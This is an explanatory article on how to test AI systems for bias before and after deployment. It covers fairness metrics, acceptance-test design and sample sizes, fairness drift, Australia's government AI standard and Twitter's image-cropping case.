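# Acceptance testing and post-deployment monitoring for bias in AI systems

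## Bias, acceptance testing and monitoring explained

Bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an unjustified or harmful systematic difference in how the system treats different groups of people, or in the errors it makes about them. Examples include a hiring tool that passes over qualified women more often than equally qualified men, and a face-matching camera that mistakes Black passers-by for wanted suspects more often than white ones. Developers can look for such differences while they build a system, but they mostly do so in controlled settings, on data that only resemble the cases the system will later handle. Two later checks address this limitation. In user acceptance testing, the people who will work with the system, or testers acting for them, try it in the users' working conditions and decide whether it may go into use. Post-deployment monitoring repeats the measurements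 while the system handles real cases.

### Gaps in outcomes and gaps in errors

*AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, points out that fairness has dozens of meanings in English alone. Britain's Equality Act is a little more specific. It protects people on the basis of characteristics such as age, disability, race and sex. It covers direct discrimination, where someone treats a person worse because of such a characteristic, and indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. A model that never receives anyone's race can still discriminate indirectly, because postcodes and job histories carry some of the same information.

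A tester can measure two kinds of gap between groups. An outcome gap means the system selects one group more often than another. An error gap means it is wrong more often about one group. Outcomes can differ for legitimate reasons, so an outcome gap is a reason to investigate but does not by itself show bias. An error gap is harder to justify, but measuring it requires knowing the correct answers.

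An invented example shows how much a finding of bias depends on the choice of measure. A tax office uses a model to flag returns for audit. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and the office later learns which returns contain an error, 400 in group A and 100 in group B. A confusion matrix sorts the cases by what the model did and what was true.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Return has an error, model flags it (true positive) | 300 | 60 |
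| Return is correct, model flags it (false positive) | 75 | 90 |
| Return has an error, model misses it (false negative) | 100 | 40 |
| Return is correct, model leaves it alone (true negative) | 525 | 810 |

Five measures follow from these eight numbers.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | all flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 375/1,000 = 37.5% | 150/1,000 = 15% |
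| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone with a correct return | 75/600 = 12.5% | 90/900 = 10% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 75/1,000 = 7.5% | 90/1,000 = 9% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 75/375 = 20% | 90/150 = 60% |
| False negative rate | missed ÷ everyone with an error | 100/400 = 25% | 40/100 = 40% |

Each group is worse off on some measures. Group A faces far more audits, and a person in A who filled in the form correctly is more likely to be audited (12.5% against 10%). But more people in group B are audited needlessly (90 against 75), and 60% of the flagged files from B turn out to have nothing wrong with them, which is B's false discovery rate. Accuracy, the share of all cases the model gets right, complicates the comparison further because it is higher for B (87% against 82.5%) despite that false discovery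 rate.

How much harm an error does depends on what a flag leads to. A taxpayer benefits when the model misses an error. If the same figures came from a hospital model that flags patients for a nurse's visit, a miss would be the main harm, and group B would clearly be worse served. For this reason, *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* treats choosing between measures as a policy choice. It cites a review of 20 studies, fewer than a quarter of which reported any fairness measure. The choice is unavoidable because moving the decision threshold (the score above which the model flags a case) changes all five figures, and no setting will equalise them all across groups.

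### Where acceptance testing comes from

Software buyers used acceptance testing long before bias in models became a concern. *An Overview of Computer Software Acceptance Testing* (Wallace, 1986) set out the practice for the US National Bureau of Standards. The customer and the developer agree on numerical acceptance criteria while they are still defining what the system must do. For example, they might require a one-second response for clearing the screen, because "fast response time" is too vague to test. Each test case lists an input and the expected output, which the tester compares with the actual output. A named person has the authority to sign off, and may accept a system with known defects or reject it with reasons.

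Wallace also notes that system testing usually happens at the developer's site, while acceptance testing happens in the customer's production environment, with the customer running it or watching. A developer who designs the acceptance tests may demonstrate only the features known to work, so the customer should add stressful and unusual cases, or hire a third party for an unbiased opinion. Current descriptions keep this division. In the University of Notre Dame's *User Acceptance Testing (UAT)*, system testing covers technical correctness, and the business users then check whether the product works for their own tasks.

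When a system's outputs are statistical, a single mismatch between the expected and actual result does not necessarily show a defect. A payroll program that pays one test employee the wrong sum has a defect, but a model that flags one correct tax return may be working as well as can reasonably be expected. The model in the example flags 165 correct returns, and no single one of those flags is evidence of bias. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), written by an international board that certifies software testers, similarly explains that one picture of a cat misclassified as a dog cannot represent a model's overall correctness. Acceptance criteria for AI therefore often have to be statistical, with a measure, a target, a margin of error and a level of confidence that together determine how many test cases are needed. For some tasks, testers also face the test oracle problem,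 which means that nobody can state the right answer to compare against. For example, users may disagree about what a good reply from a virtual assistant looks like.

ISTQB's sample criterion for bias is that a prison sentencing system should not discriminate between racial groups on "the specified fairness metric". By Wallace's standard this is incomplete, because it does not name the metric or say how large a gap the customer will tolerate, and both can determine whether a system passes. The tax office's model, for example, would pass if false positive rates had to be within three percentage points of each other, but would fail by a wide margin if the same limit applied to false discovery rates.

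*RAI Acceptance Testing*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, applies contractual acceptance testing to ethical requirements. The customer and developers write each requirement as a testable criterion and record who fixed what. The agency suggests appointing a testing leader for each principle, so that if monitoring later reveals bias, the report goes to the person who led the bias tests. It acknowledges that such tests may not cover every concern.

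### The checks along a system's life

Acceptance testing is one of several chances to catch bias. The table gives the full sequence of checks. Few systems go through all of them, and the order can vary.

| Stage | Who runs it | On what data | Power to stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer testing | The developer | Past cases kept out of training | The developer can retrain or abandon the model |
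| Acceptance testing | The future users, or testers they hire | Cases chosen to resemble the users' own | Whoever holds sign-off can refuse it |
| Silent trial | The organisation that may adopt it | Live cases, with outputs hidden from those who decide | The organisation can walk away before the system affects anyone |
| Pilot | The same organisation, for a limited period | Live cases with real consequences | The organisation can end it, though some people have already borne the errors |
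| Release | The manager responsible | Evidence from the earlier stages | Last decision before full use |
| Monitoring | The operator, the vendor or both | Live cases, measured again in each monitoring window (a set period or number of cases) | Depends on limits and authority agreed beforehand |
| Periodic audit | An outside auditor or a regulator | Records of a past period | An auditor usually just reports; a law or a court may force a change |

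The silent trial and the pilot have precedents in ordinary software testing. Wallace described parallel testing, in which customers keep using the old system while they try the new one, and listed pilot operation among the methods a test manager could choose. The two differ more for AI systems that make decisions about people. A silent trial shows what the model would have done with real cases, but not how staff respond to it, because they never see its outputs. A pilot shows both, but it can harm the people in it.

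*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts the whole period after a system enters "at least partial working operation" as post-deployment, so deployment arguably begins with the pilot. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, and it makes fairly clear that the weak point of monitoring is deciding when and how to respond. Workshop participants asked for baselines and for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and some did not know what the plan was once an anomaly appeared. An acceptance test ends in a decision because someone has to sign it off, but monitoring leads to one only if the organisation arranges for it.

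### The three things every bias check needs

To compare errors between groups, a tester needs the system's outputs, each person's group, and the true outcome, or ground-truth label, for each output. Testers rarely have all three.

Before release, developers often have true outcomes because they work with past cases whose outcomes were recorded. These records may or may not include group membership. Developers do not yet have outputs for the people the system will serve, produced in the setting where staff will use it. Past records are also flawed because they contain only what earlier officials chose to investigate.

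Testers can avoid some of these problems by inventing cases. For example, they can change only the applicant's sex on a loan application and see whether the output changes. ISTQB calls this disparate impact analysis and warns that the altered cases must stay realistic. The method doesn't need true outcomes or anyone's personal data. But it can easily miss indirect discrimination, because other details that tend to differ between men and women stay the same.

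After release, by contrast, there are thousands of outputs, but sensitive attributes and labels are scarce. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that data protection law may prevent an organisation from collecting sensitive attributes, and that some labels come too late to be useful. A lender, for example, learns of a default long after making the loan. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that operators often know little about who their users are. Some organisations ask volunteers to state their group, or estimate it from names and addresses and accept some error.

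True outcomes can also be known for only some cases, often those the system flagged, which is called the selective labels problem. In practice, a tax office learns the truth only about the returns it audits. In the example above, it would know that 90 of the 150 flagged people in group B had done nothing wrong, but it would not know about the 40 errors the model missed. It could still compute the selection rate, the false positive share and the false discovery rate, because none of these requires true outcomes for unflagged cases. It could not compute the false positive rate or the false negative rate. Both error measures still available make group B look worse off, while the one that made group A look worse off can no longer be computed. The data an organisation holds can therefore determine which group appears to be treated unfairly.

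### How bias appears after release

A model can pass a sound acceptance test and become biased later, even if no one changes it. Researchers call a change over time in the gap between groups "fairness drift".

One cause is a change in how common the condition is. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers a hospital whose model learned from 2019 data, and points out that the prevalence of a disease often changes by different amounts in different groups. In the tax example, suppose a simpler form halves the number of faulty returns in group A, from 400 to 200, and the model still catches 75% of them and flags 12.5% of the correct returns. It now wrongly flags 100 people in group A, up from 75. The group's false discovery rate doubles to 40%, and its false positive share rises from 7.5% to 10%, overtaking group B's 9%. The false positive and false negative rates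 have not changed, so a monitor that tracked only those would not detect these changes.

Outputs can also become outdated. Cook County, Illinois, sets a taxable value for each home and keeps it for about three years. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) measured how far the county over-valued cheap homes relative to expensive ones, using a slope that is zero when treatment is even. In the southern suburbs the slope was −0.46 in 2017. Prices in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods then nearly doubled by 2022, while those in the most expensive fifth rose by about a quarter, and the slope eased to −0.38 before the county revised any values. A new machine-learning system reached these suburbs in 2023, just as the boom stalled. It set values too high where prices had risen fastest and brought no detectable gain in fairness, although the same system had removed about half of the distortion in Chicago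 two years earlier. Drift can evidently help a disadvantaged group as well as hurt it. Liu warns that a check made at one date may credit or blame the model for changes caused by the market.

Inputs also change. ISTQB distinguishes data drift, a change in the cases coming in, from concept drift, a change in the right answer for a given case. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital model that issued alerts for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its alerts rose by 43% when the pandemic changed the mix of patients, and the model was out of use for a time. That episode concerned patients as a whole, but if such a change mainly affects one group's records, it opens a gap in performance between that group and others.

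Bias can also come from the people who use a system. Leslie and colleagues include both staff who rely on it too much and staff who distrust it among the sources. If caseworkers learn to overrule the model's flags for one group and accept them for another, the final decisions diverge while the scores stay the same, so monitoring only the scores will miss the bias.

A developer can also introduce bias by updating a model. Davis and colleagues tested updates meant to keep a model's overall performance steady, and found that some restored fairness between groups while others widened the gap. ISTQB treats an updated model as a new system that needs to be tested again, and many chatbots are updated periodically.

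Overall performance is a poor way to detect these problems. In one experiment in *FMMO* (2026), a paper on monitoring models whose true outcomes arrive late, accuracy fell only slightly after the data drifted, while the gap in false positive rates between the protected group and the rest widened by more than 6%. A standard tool for explaining the model's predictions did not reveal the change either, because age was not among the five most influential inputs before or after the drift. The harm was visible only in false positive rates computed separately for each group, which require the true outcomes.

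## Acceptance tests for bias in Australia's government AI standard

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) covers how Australian government agencies buy, build and run AI, and it explicitly calls for user acceptance testing. It has 42 statements covering a system from design to retirement, each with numbered criteria. An agency must satisfy the required criteria to meet the standard, and the other criteria are recommended.

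Criterion 108, under Statement 30, requires agencies to carry out user acceptance testing and scenario testing with "a diversity of end users in their operating contexts", using real-world scenarios. Most criteria come with explanatory notes, but this one has none. It doesn't specify in what respects testers should be diverse, how many are needed or what result would count as a failure, and it doesn't mention bias.

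The standard deals with bias mainly in Statement 6, which requires agencies to identify how bias could arise, assess its impact and manage it throughout the system's life. Its definition of bias comes from an international standard and covers any systematic difference in treatment, including desirable ones such as extra help for a disadvantaged group. Most of the practical advice is in the non-mandatory notes, which recommend choosing fairness metrics at the design stage and calculating them for each group. The notes also list fairness testing and user acceptance testing as separate activities.

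The main criteria that bear on testing and monitoring for bias are these:

| What the agency does | Criterion | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model for bias and test any remedies | 86 | Required |
| Run acceptance tests with diverse users | 108 | Required |
| Re-test after changes (the notes include checks for lost fairness) | 109 | Recommended |
| Release the system in phases | 117 | Required |
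| Prepare a way back to the last stable version | 123 | Recommended |
| Define alerts (the notes cover thresholds and who receives them) | 125 | Recommended |
| Test periodically, and monitor for drift and unintended consequences | 128, 130, 135 | Required |

Criterion 128 requires "a clear framework to manage any issues". But an agency could meet every required criterion without deciding how large a gap between groups must be before someone has to be told. Rao and colleagues found the same weakness in monitoring generally. Re-testing after changes is also optional, which is odd given the evidence from Davis and colleagues that an update can widen gaps. The monitoring notes include an unusually good suggestion to check whether some demographic groups are not using the system at all, which error rates would not reveal.

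### How far the standard binds anyone

Even the standard's required criteria bind only agencies that adopt it. The government's updated AI policy took effect on 15 December 2025 (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026) and covers most federal bodies outside defence and intelligence. Its chapter *Preparedness and operations*, by the Digital Transformation Agency, describes applying the standard as "strongly recommended".

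The same chapter does impose some duties, such as staff training and a process for handling AI incidents. The duties to assess and monitor particular AI systems are in another chapter, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*. Agencies must finish an impact assessment before they deploy a system that falls under the policy, monitor the system regularly and review high-risk uses at least every 12 months. They have until mid-December 2026 to begin these assessments and until 30 April 2027 to deal with systems already in use, so there is little experience to judge the duties by. The duties do not explicitly include user acceptance testing, but the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* describes a pilot of the assessment in which officials were asked to explain how they would define and measure fairness.

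The standard is weaker still for systems that a vendor builds and runs. Its monitoring criteria apply in full, but its evaluation criteria, including the one on acceptance testing, apply only conditionally, because the agency may need the vendor's agreement. An agency that wants to test such a system for bias should therefore secure the right to do so in the contract.

On 4 June the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published an addendum on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. All the original criteria still apply. The new evaluation criteria cover task completion, the use of software tools and memory, but do not mention bias or user acceptance testing.

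Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of whether the standard reduces bias. Before releasing it, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) compared its statements with a selection of government AI projects, but this showed only which statements could apply to which kind of project. The nearest evidence concerns the tax office's governance of AI in general. Poole (2026), the DTA's deputy chief executive, told the chairs of government audit committees that the national audit office had found this governance only partly effective, and that the lesson was "the gap between having a framework and having evidence that the framework is working". The tax office did not expect to finish its agency-wide approach to monitoring AI models until December 2026, according to IDM's *ATO's AI Governance Falls Short, Audit Reveals*.

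### The British framework and the CSIRO pattern

The British counterpart is less formal but gives more numbers. Boban's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025), written for a cross-government group of software testers, is a "living tool" that departments can adapt. It separates bias measurement from user acceptance testing, which it combines with an ethical review as the final gate before deployment. Its sample reports include a model that misses 5% of cases in one group and 9% in another, a system that passes because no disparity exceeds 3%, and a yearly audit that finds differences within 2%. These figures are illustrative, and Boban doesn't explain why 3% would be tolerable. If a disparity remains after testing, someone should sign it off and give reasons.

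In CSIRO's pattern, which treats acceptance tests as a contract, the customer can write the tests before the developers build the feature, so the tests cannot just describe what the developers produced. CSIRO also recommends assessing the test cases for ethical quality.

### Choosing the harm, the groups and the limit

None of the three documents contains a finished test, so this section develops one. Suppose a welfare agency wants to buy a tool that reads applications for hardship payments and sends each one to either an urgent queue, which caseworkers open within two days, or a standard queue, where people wait about six weeks. Caseworkers still decide every claim.

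The agency first considers the harm each kind of error could cause. If the tool puts someone with no food in the standard queue, that person may wait six weeks for help. Marking a non-urgent application as urgent wastes a few minutes of a caseworker's time. The main measure should therefore be the false negative rate, which here is the share of urgent applications that the tool sends to the standard queue.

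Because the tool reads free text, it may disadvantage people who write English as a second language. The application form already asks for a preferred language, which the agency can use to approximate this group. The agency will probably want to examine other groups too, such as disabled and Indigenous applicants, but each comparison needs enough cases and adds a risk of a false alarm. With five independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" gap by luck is about 23%. The agency should name its main comparison in advance and treat unexpected gaps in the others as reasons for a further test.

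The agency also needs to decide how large a gap it will tolerate. If second-language writers send in 2,000 urgent applications a year, a gap of five percentage points would mean that about 100 more of these applicants wait six weeks than if the tool served them as well as everyone else. No statistical formula can determine whether that is acceptable, but an official will probably think harder about approving a limit described as "100 people" than one described as "5%". In this example, the agency sets its limit at five points.

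A limit on the gap alone would allow a tool that missed 40% of urgent cases in both groups. The agency therefore also requires that the tool not miss urgent cases in either group more often than caseworkers do when they sort applications by hand. The Australian standard's notes recommend this kind of baseline comparison with manual processing.

All of this should be written down before testing starts. *System Acceptance Testing*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, advises agreeing on measurable criteria with the system's users, its business owners, and risk and compliance staff.

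### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the tool misses 10% of urgent applications from first-language writers and 15% from second-language writers. Whether a test will detect this difference depends largely on the number of cases. Two conventions fix the number. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of reporting a gap when none exists. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a gap that does exist. For two equal groups with error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed in each is approximately

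n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 10% and 15%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 cases per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting small gaps requires a very large number of cases.

| Error rates in the two groups | Cases needed in each group |
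|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | about 60 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 |

These must be urgent cases, because the false negative rate is calculated only from urgent cases. If one application in five is urgent, a random sample would need about 3,400 applications from each group. The agency can save work by using old applications that caseworkers judged urgent. Those judgements may also be biased, particularly if caseworkers found second-language applications harder to read too. Two experienced caseworkers should therefore re-read a mixed sample, including applications that their colleagues judged standard, without seeing the earlier decision or the tool's output.

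The pass rule needs as much care as the sample size. Suppose the agency tests 683 urgent applications from each group, and the tool misses 68 from first-language writers (10%) and 89 from second-language writers (13%). The gap is about three points, and its 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.3 to 6.5 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but it also includes gaps above the agency's five-point limit.

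The tool passes if the criterion was "no significant difference", but fails if the whole interval had to lie below five points. The second criterion is much better, because the first makes a smaller test easier to pass. With just 30 cases per group, the chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 15% is about 9%, so a vendor with a biased tool has an incentive to propose a small test.

The stricter rule can require more test cases. If the tool's true miss rate is 10% in both groups, it needs about 570 cases per group to have an 80% chance of passing. If the true gap is two percentage points, which the agency has said it can accept, it needs about 1,700 per group for the same chance. The agency should also fix the number of cases before testing, because adding cases until the result looks good makes it more likely to accept a tool that should fail.

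### Writing paired scenarios

Old applications show the size of the gap but not its cause. Second-language writers may leave out details that the tool relies on, or they may apply for different reasons. To test whether the tool reacts to the language itself, the agency can write pairs of applications with the same facts that differ only in the signal of group membership.

One version of the message might read, "My landlord wants me out by Friday and I have no money for food," and the other, "Landlord say I go out Friday. Money for food I don't have." Both are urgent and should go to the same queue. The Australian standard's notes call this metamorphic testing, which means checking a rule about how the output should respond to a change in the input. Here the rule is that the queue should stay the same when only the wording changes.

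Second-language speakers should write the second-language version in each pair, because a developer's imitation of broken English may be a caricature. Someone else should then check that both versions contain the same facts, since a version that left out "Friday" would give the tool a legitimate reason to treat it as less urgent. For other groups the change can be simpler, such as a different name or the mention of a wheelchair in a claim where it does not affect urgency.

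Suppose the agency runs 200 pairs, all urgent, with these results:

| | Second-language version: urgent queue | Second-language version: missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent version: urgent queue | 172 | 14 |
| Fluent version: missed | 4 | 10 |

The tool missed 12% of the second-language versions (24 of 200) and 7% of the fluent ones (14 of 200). In 18 pairs, the two versions went to different queues. The tool missed only the second-language version in 14 of these pairs and only the fluent version in 4. If the wording made no difference, either version would be equally likely to be the one missed, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. The agency therefore has fairly good evidence that the wording matters. Two separate groups of 200 applications with the same miss rates would not have given a significant result. Pairing removes most of the other differences between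 cases, so the test needs fewer cases.

Some tools give different answers to the same input on different runs, so the two applications in some pairs will get different results for that reason alone. The agency should run each version of an application several times and compare how often each reaches the urgent queue. The 12% and 7% describe invented applications, so they cannot replace rates measured on real ones.

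### Recruiting testers and recording results

The sessions with people are in addition to the measured tests. For this tool, "end users" means both the caseworkers who work through the queues and the members of the public who fill in the form. The agency might recruit 12 caseworkers from several offices and 24 past or likely applicants, including 12 who write English as a second language and six who use screen readers, which read a page aloud to blind people. According to the notes to the Australian standard, test subjects should have had no part in developing the system, and testers and developers should be somewhat independent of each other.

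Their "operating contexts" also matter, so an applicant who normally applies on an old phone should test on one, and a caseworker should test with a full queue and the usual interruptions. Each applicant fills in the form for a prepared situation, such as a sudden eviction, and each caseworker works through a mixed batch of results. The organisers watch where people hesitate or give up, and afterwards ask them what they thought the questions meant.

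A good result from such a session is only weak evidence that the tool's failure rate is low. Suppose 30 people submit urgent claims and the tool sends all 30 to the right queue. If its true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 30 successes would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The result therefore makes failure rates much above 10% unlikely, but it is still compatible with a rate of 8% or 9%. In general, if n trials produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure.

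For each case, the agency records the input, the expected queue, the actual queue, the version of the tool and the tester's comments. FINOS recommends keeping evidence such as screenshots and logs, and linking each test to the requirement it covers. The version matters because a vendor may update the tool partway through the test, and results from two versions cannot be combined into one.

### Sign-off and what a failure triggers

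The official who runs the hardship payment should make the decision, since that person will answer for late payments. FINOS would add the head of risk or other senior staff where appropriate. The vendor and the project team supply evidence but have no vote. Boban recommends that both technical staff and policy or legal staff review the bias results, so in this case a discrimination lawyer sees them before the official signs.

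The agency also decides in advance what each kind of failure will lead to.

| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The confidence interval for the gap reaches five points or more | No release. The vendor has a fixed period to improve the tool, and the agency then repeats the test on fresh cases |
| The tool misses more urgent cases than caseworkers do, in either group | The same |
| Paired scenarios split clearly against one group | The vendor must find the cause before release, even if the gap is within the limit |
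| A tester cannot complete or understand the form | The agency corrects the form and tries it again with similar users |
| The tool produces an offensive description of an applicant | No release until the vendor finds the cause and the agency has re-tested |

Fresh cases are necessary because a vendor that has seen the failures can correct those cases without improving the tool in general. The contract should also set out what happens after a second failure, for example that the agency can leave without paying. Otherwise the official may have to either accept a biased tool or waste the budget.

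The tool fails on the results above because the interval for the gap reaches 6.5 points. The pairs suggest that the wording of applications explains at least part of the gap. The official could still release the tool, for instance with a rule that a caseworker reads every second-language application on the day it arrives. That decision would need written reasons and a date for review.

If a later version passes, the agency keeps the test cases. When the vendor updates the tool, the agency can run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the gaps. The Australian standard calls this back-to-back testing. The agency can also use the five-point limit as the alert threshold for monitoring. A silent trial on live cases would be sensible before release, because even recent applications may differ from those arriving now.

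### What a few dozen testers can find

A session with 36 people is good at finding faults that affect most members of a group. If a fault in the form stops half of all screen-reader users from reaching the box for urgent needs, there is about a 98% chance that at least one of the six screen-reader users in the session will encounter it. One person who cannot submit a claim is enough to show that the form needs repair, so the agency can act without statistics.

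The same session can reveal wording that people misunderstand, such as a question about an "eviction notice" that means nothing to someone sleeping on a cousin's sofa. It can also reveal wrong assumptions about users, for example that everyone has a fixed address or their own phone. Caseworkers may spot an offensive output, such as a summary that calls an applicant "barely literate". A measured test set would miss most of these problems because it contains only applications that people managed to submit and records only which queue each application went to.

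A small group of testers cannot reliably detect differences in error rates. If the tool misses 15% of urgent claims from second-language writers and 10% from others, 12 testers from each group would produce an average of 1.8 and 1.2 misses respectively, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Each tester also sees only one result, so they cannot know whether a similar claim in better English went to the urgent queue. People may also fail to recognise bias when they see it. The agency needs the measured test set to check for error gaps, rare failures and problems affecting small groups.

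The agency should hold the sessions before it measures anything, because the testers will almost certainly lead it to reword the form. That will change what applicants write and therefore the text the tool reads. Old applications will be a poorer guide to new ones, so the agency may have to collect some applications on the revised form before it can measure the gap it cares about.

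## Twitter's photo cropping and what users notice

In 2018 Twitter, the social network now called X, began using a machine-learning model to decide which part of a photo to show in people's timelines. The model, trained on recordings of human eye movements, gave each region of a photo a saliency score, which predicted how likely people were to look there first. The software centred the crop on the highest-scoring point, so if two people stood far apart in a photo, the preview might show only one of them.

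Twitter tested the model for bias before release. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), staff placed two faces in one image, in random order, and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. They compared white faces with Black, Indian and Asian ones, and men with women, and ran 200 trials for each comparison. The company said its analyses had not shown racial or gender bias, but it did not publish the test at the time.

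In September 2020 a user posted a screenshot of a video call to show that the calling software had trouble recognising a darker-skinned colleague. Twitter's preview of the screenshot showed only the lighter-skinned user. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes the tests that followed. The user flipped the picture so that the two people changed sides, and the preview still showed the same person. Another user put Mitch McConnell, a white US senator, and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that the colour of their ties, red for McConnell and blue for Obama, might explain the result, so a user swapped the ties, and McConnell appeared again. Other people varied the background and the contrast, or tried cartoon characters and dogs.

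On 1 October Twitter promised to rely less on the automatic crop. It began testing uncropped previews with a small group of users in March 2021 and gave them to everyone in May.

### Why the company and its users disagreed

After the complaints, three Twitter employees systematically tested whether the model favoured some groups over others. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, used photos of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that records many people's gender and ethnic group. To compare two groups, they drew one photo at random from each, joined the photos side by side and noted which one the model favoured. They repeated this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. An unbiased model would favour each group half the time. The table combines their figures with those in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021).

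| Groups compared | Group the model favoured | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

The margin of error is about one percentage point, so the gaps are real for this set of photos, though most are modest. Twitter's first test was too small to find them reliably. With 200 trials, it would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in five if the true preference were 54%, and about six times in ten if it were 58%.

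The choice of photos may also have mattered. When Yee and colleagues had the model score each photo separately and then compared the scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed and the preference for white women over Black women shrank. They suspect contrast is the reason, because most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. A Twitter user had run 92 trials on a plain white background, and the model favoured Black faces, as expected if contrast is responsible. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, two careful testers could reach opposite conclusions by choosing different portraits.

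Another reason the test failed, according to Shen and colleagues, is that people used the cropping tool in ways its developers had not anticipated. That may be true, but the small number of trials would be enough to explain the result.

The users' examples made a modest preference look overwhelming. A model that favours white people in 54% of random pairs still favours Black people in the other 46%, so anyone who tries a few photos will probably find examples of both, and the ones that look racist are much more likely to spread. Flipping the picture and swapping the ties were sensible checks, but they only showed that the result was stable for those two portraits. The software also used only the highest-scoring point, however small its lead, and cropped a given photo the same way every time, so a tiny difference in scores could look like a fixed rule.

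The users were right about the direction of the racial gap, but the measurements gave less support to their other complaints. Some people had reported that the model preferred men. In January 2019, users discussed one such case, a news photo of two women and two men in which the crop removed only the women's heads. The measurements showed a preference for women. Others suspected that the model focused on women's bodies. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photos of each sex, chosen because they were likely to show the whole body, and found at most three per sex in which the crop missed the head. In those photos, the crop usually focused on something like the number on a sports shirt. They acknowledge that this check was preliminary and that a crop of a woman's body can demean her whatever the reason for it.

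Twitter had promised to change the product months before these numbers appeared. It concluded that cropping "is a decision best made by people", and that even a perfectly even-handed model would take a choice away from the person posting the photo, so it did not try to equalise the model's preferences. The decision was probably easier because Twitter could do without automatic cropping. A welfare agency that finds a similar gap in a system it depends on has a harder choice.

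The company also published its code so that others could repeat the analysis. *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, by an outside tester, looked for class bias, which Twitter's own study had not examined. The tester used pictures of household objects and rooms labelled by income, and found that the model tended to favour expensive objects but cheap rooms.

### Noticing bias in controlled experiments

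The people who tested Twitter's crops already suspected that something was wrong. Experiments with people who have no such suspicion are less encouraging.

Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, showed 769 people a prototype system for recognising facial expressions, along with examples of the photos used to train it. They ran three experiments:

- In the first, the happy faces in the training data were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black.
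- In the second, some participants saw training data with only white faces in both categories.
- The third had equal numbers of Black and white participants and five versions of the data: happy white and sad Black faces, the reverse, all white, all Black, and a version in which race and emotion were unrelated.

The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. Most noticed no bias in the training data, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. Black participants were more likely than white ones to see it, often only when the unhappy faces were Black. The university's account does not give the size of that difference. Participants were much better at recognising bias when they could see the system misclassify Black faces and classify white ones correctly.

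In a second experiment, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether people correct biased advice when they make the final decision. They recruited 528 people to screen job applicants and gave them four minutes per job to choose three of five candidates. Two candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good CVs. The fifth was unqualified, to disguise the study's purpose and catch inattentive participants. Anyone who avoided the fifth candidate therefore had to pick both candidates from one group and only one from the other.

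Each participant first chose without any advice. They then made three more choices, in random order, with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated the AI but based the moderate bias on the preferences of three real language models. The table shows the results for high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst.

| Advice | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Estimated chance that a participant picked two white candidates |
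|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% |
| Severely pro-white | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

With moderately biased advice, participants' choices matched the AI's almost exactly. They resisted severely biased advice a little, but it still shifted their choices by about 40 percentage points in either direction. Wilson said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor largely followed them. When the advice favoured only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these people became about 45 points less likely to choose a white majority.

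One reason for caution is that the four serious candidates were equally qualified, so following the advice did not mean choosing a worse applicant, and each decision could seem reasonable to the person making it. The participants were also paid volunteers deciding about fictional people, rather than trained staff such as the operators who check face-recognition matches for British police. But participants with hiring experience did not do detectably better. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to increase the selection of candidates who did not fit a job's racial stereotype by up to 13%, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

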